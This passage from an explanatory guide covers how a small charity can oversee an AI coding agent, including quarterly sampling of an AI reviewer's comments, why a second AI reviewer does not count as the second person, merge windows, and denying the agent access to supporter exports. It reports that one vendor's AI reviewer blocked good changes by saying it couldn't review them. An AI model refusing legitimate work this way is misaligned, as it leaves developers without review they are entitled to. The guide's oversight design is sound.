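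Some human checks can come after release. Rewind holds a formal review every quarter, in which people compare revert rates and read a sample of the AI reviewer's comments. A sample is likely to reveal repeated mistakes but can easily miss rare ones, and a later check can't retrieve leaked data. Checking after release therefore suits menu repairs but not exports.

### Who is the second person when there is only one developer?

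The charity probably doesn't need a SOC 2 report, but it has the same problem as small companies that do. Akerman (2026) writes in *The SOC 2 Catch 22 That Holds Small Companies in Place* that one or two people at these companies often develop, release and approve the same work. A second review, documented approvals or shared oversight can reduce the risk when a company can't fully separate these jobs.

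The second person doesn't always have to be a programmer. The charity's director can buy a test ticket and check the charge, compare the old and new donation forms, or confirm that a migration leaves 4,210 supporters in the table. But the director can't judge whether a payment change has a hidden fault. For payment code and migrations, the charity could pay an outside developer for six hours a year, which would cost $600 at $100 an hour.

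Another AI reviewer can flag problems but shouldn't count as the second person, since models can share the same weaknesses. Rewind tried requiring agreement from a second vendor's reviewer, but dropped the requirement because that reviewer blocked good changes by replying that it couldn't review them. Rewind now shows engineers the second opinion only as advice.

Because the developer works only on Tuesdays and Thursdays, the agent should merge code only on those mornings, when somebody can watch the site and revert a fault. Library updates, migrations and newly activated features should also wait for those days. Corrections to the opening hours don't need to wait, and switching off the agent should not wait either. The charity needs an emergency contact for serious security fixes, because a vulnerability that becomes public on Thursday evening would otherwise stay open until Tuesday.

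The charity should give the agent no access to some work, not even to prepare it, if nobody can check the result, if the charity can't enforce a narrow limit, or if the job is too rare to save much time. The supporter export is one example. If an agent saved staff $5 a month on it, a 0.03 percentage point increase in the yearly chance of a leak would cancel the $60 annual saving, given a possible loss of $200,000. An agent would also save little time on refunds, since there is only one a month and staff can find a duplicate payment themselves in a few minutes.

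The charity should also decide in advance what happens if its developer leaves. The agent can keep correcting opening hours, but from that day it should lose permission to merge code, because nobody would be there to fix what it breaks.
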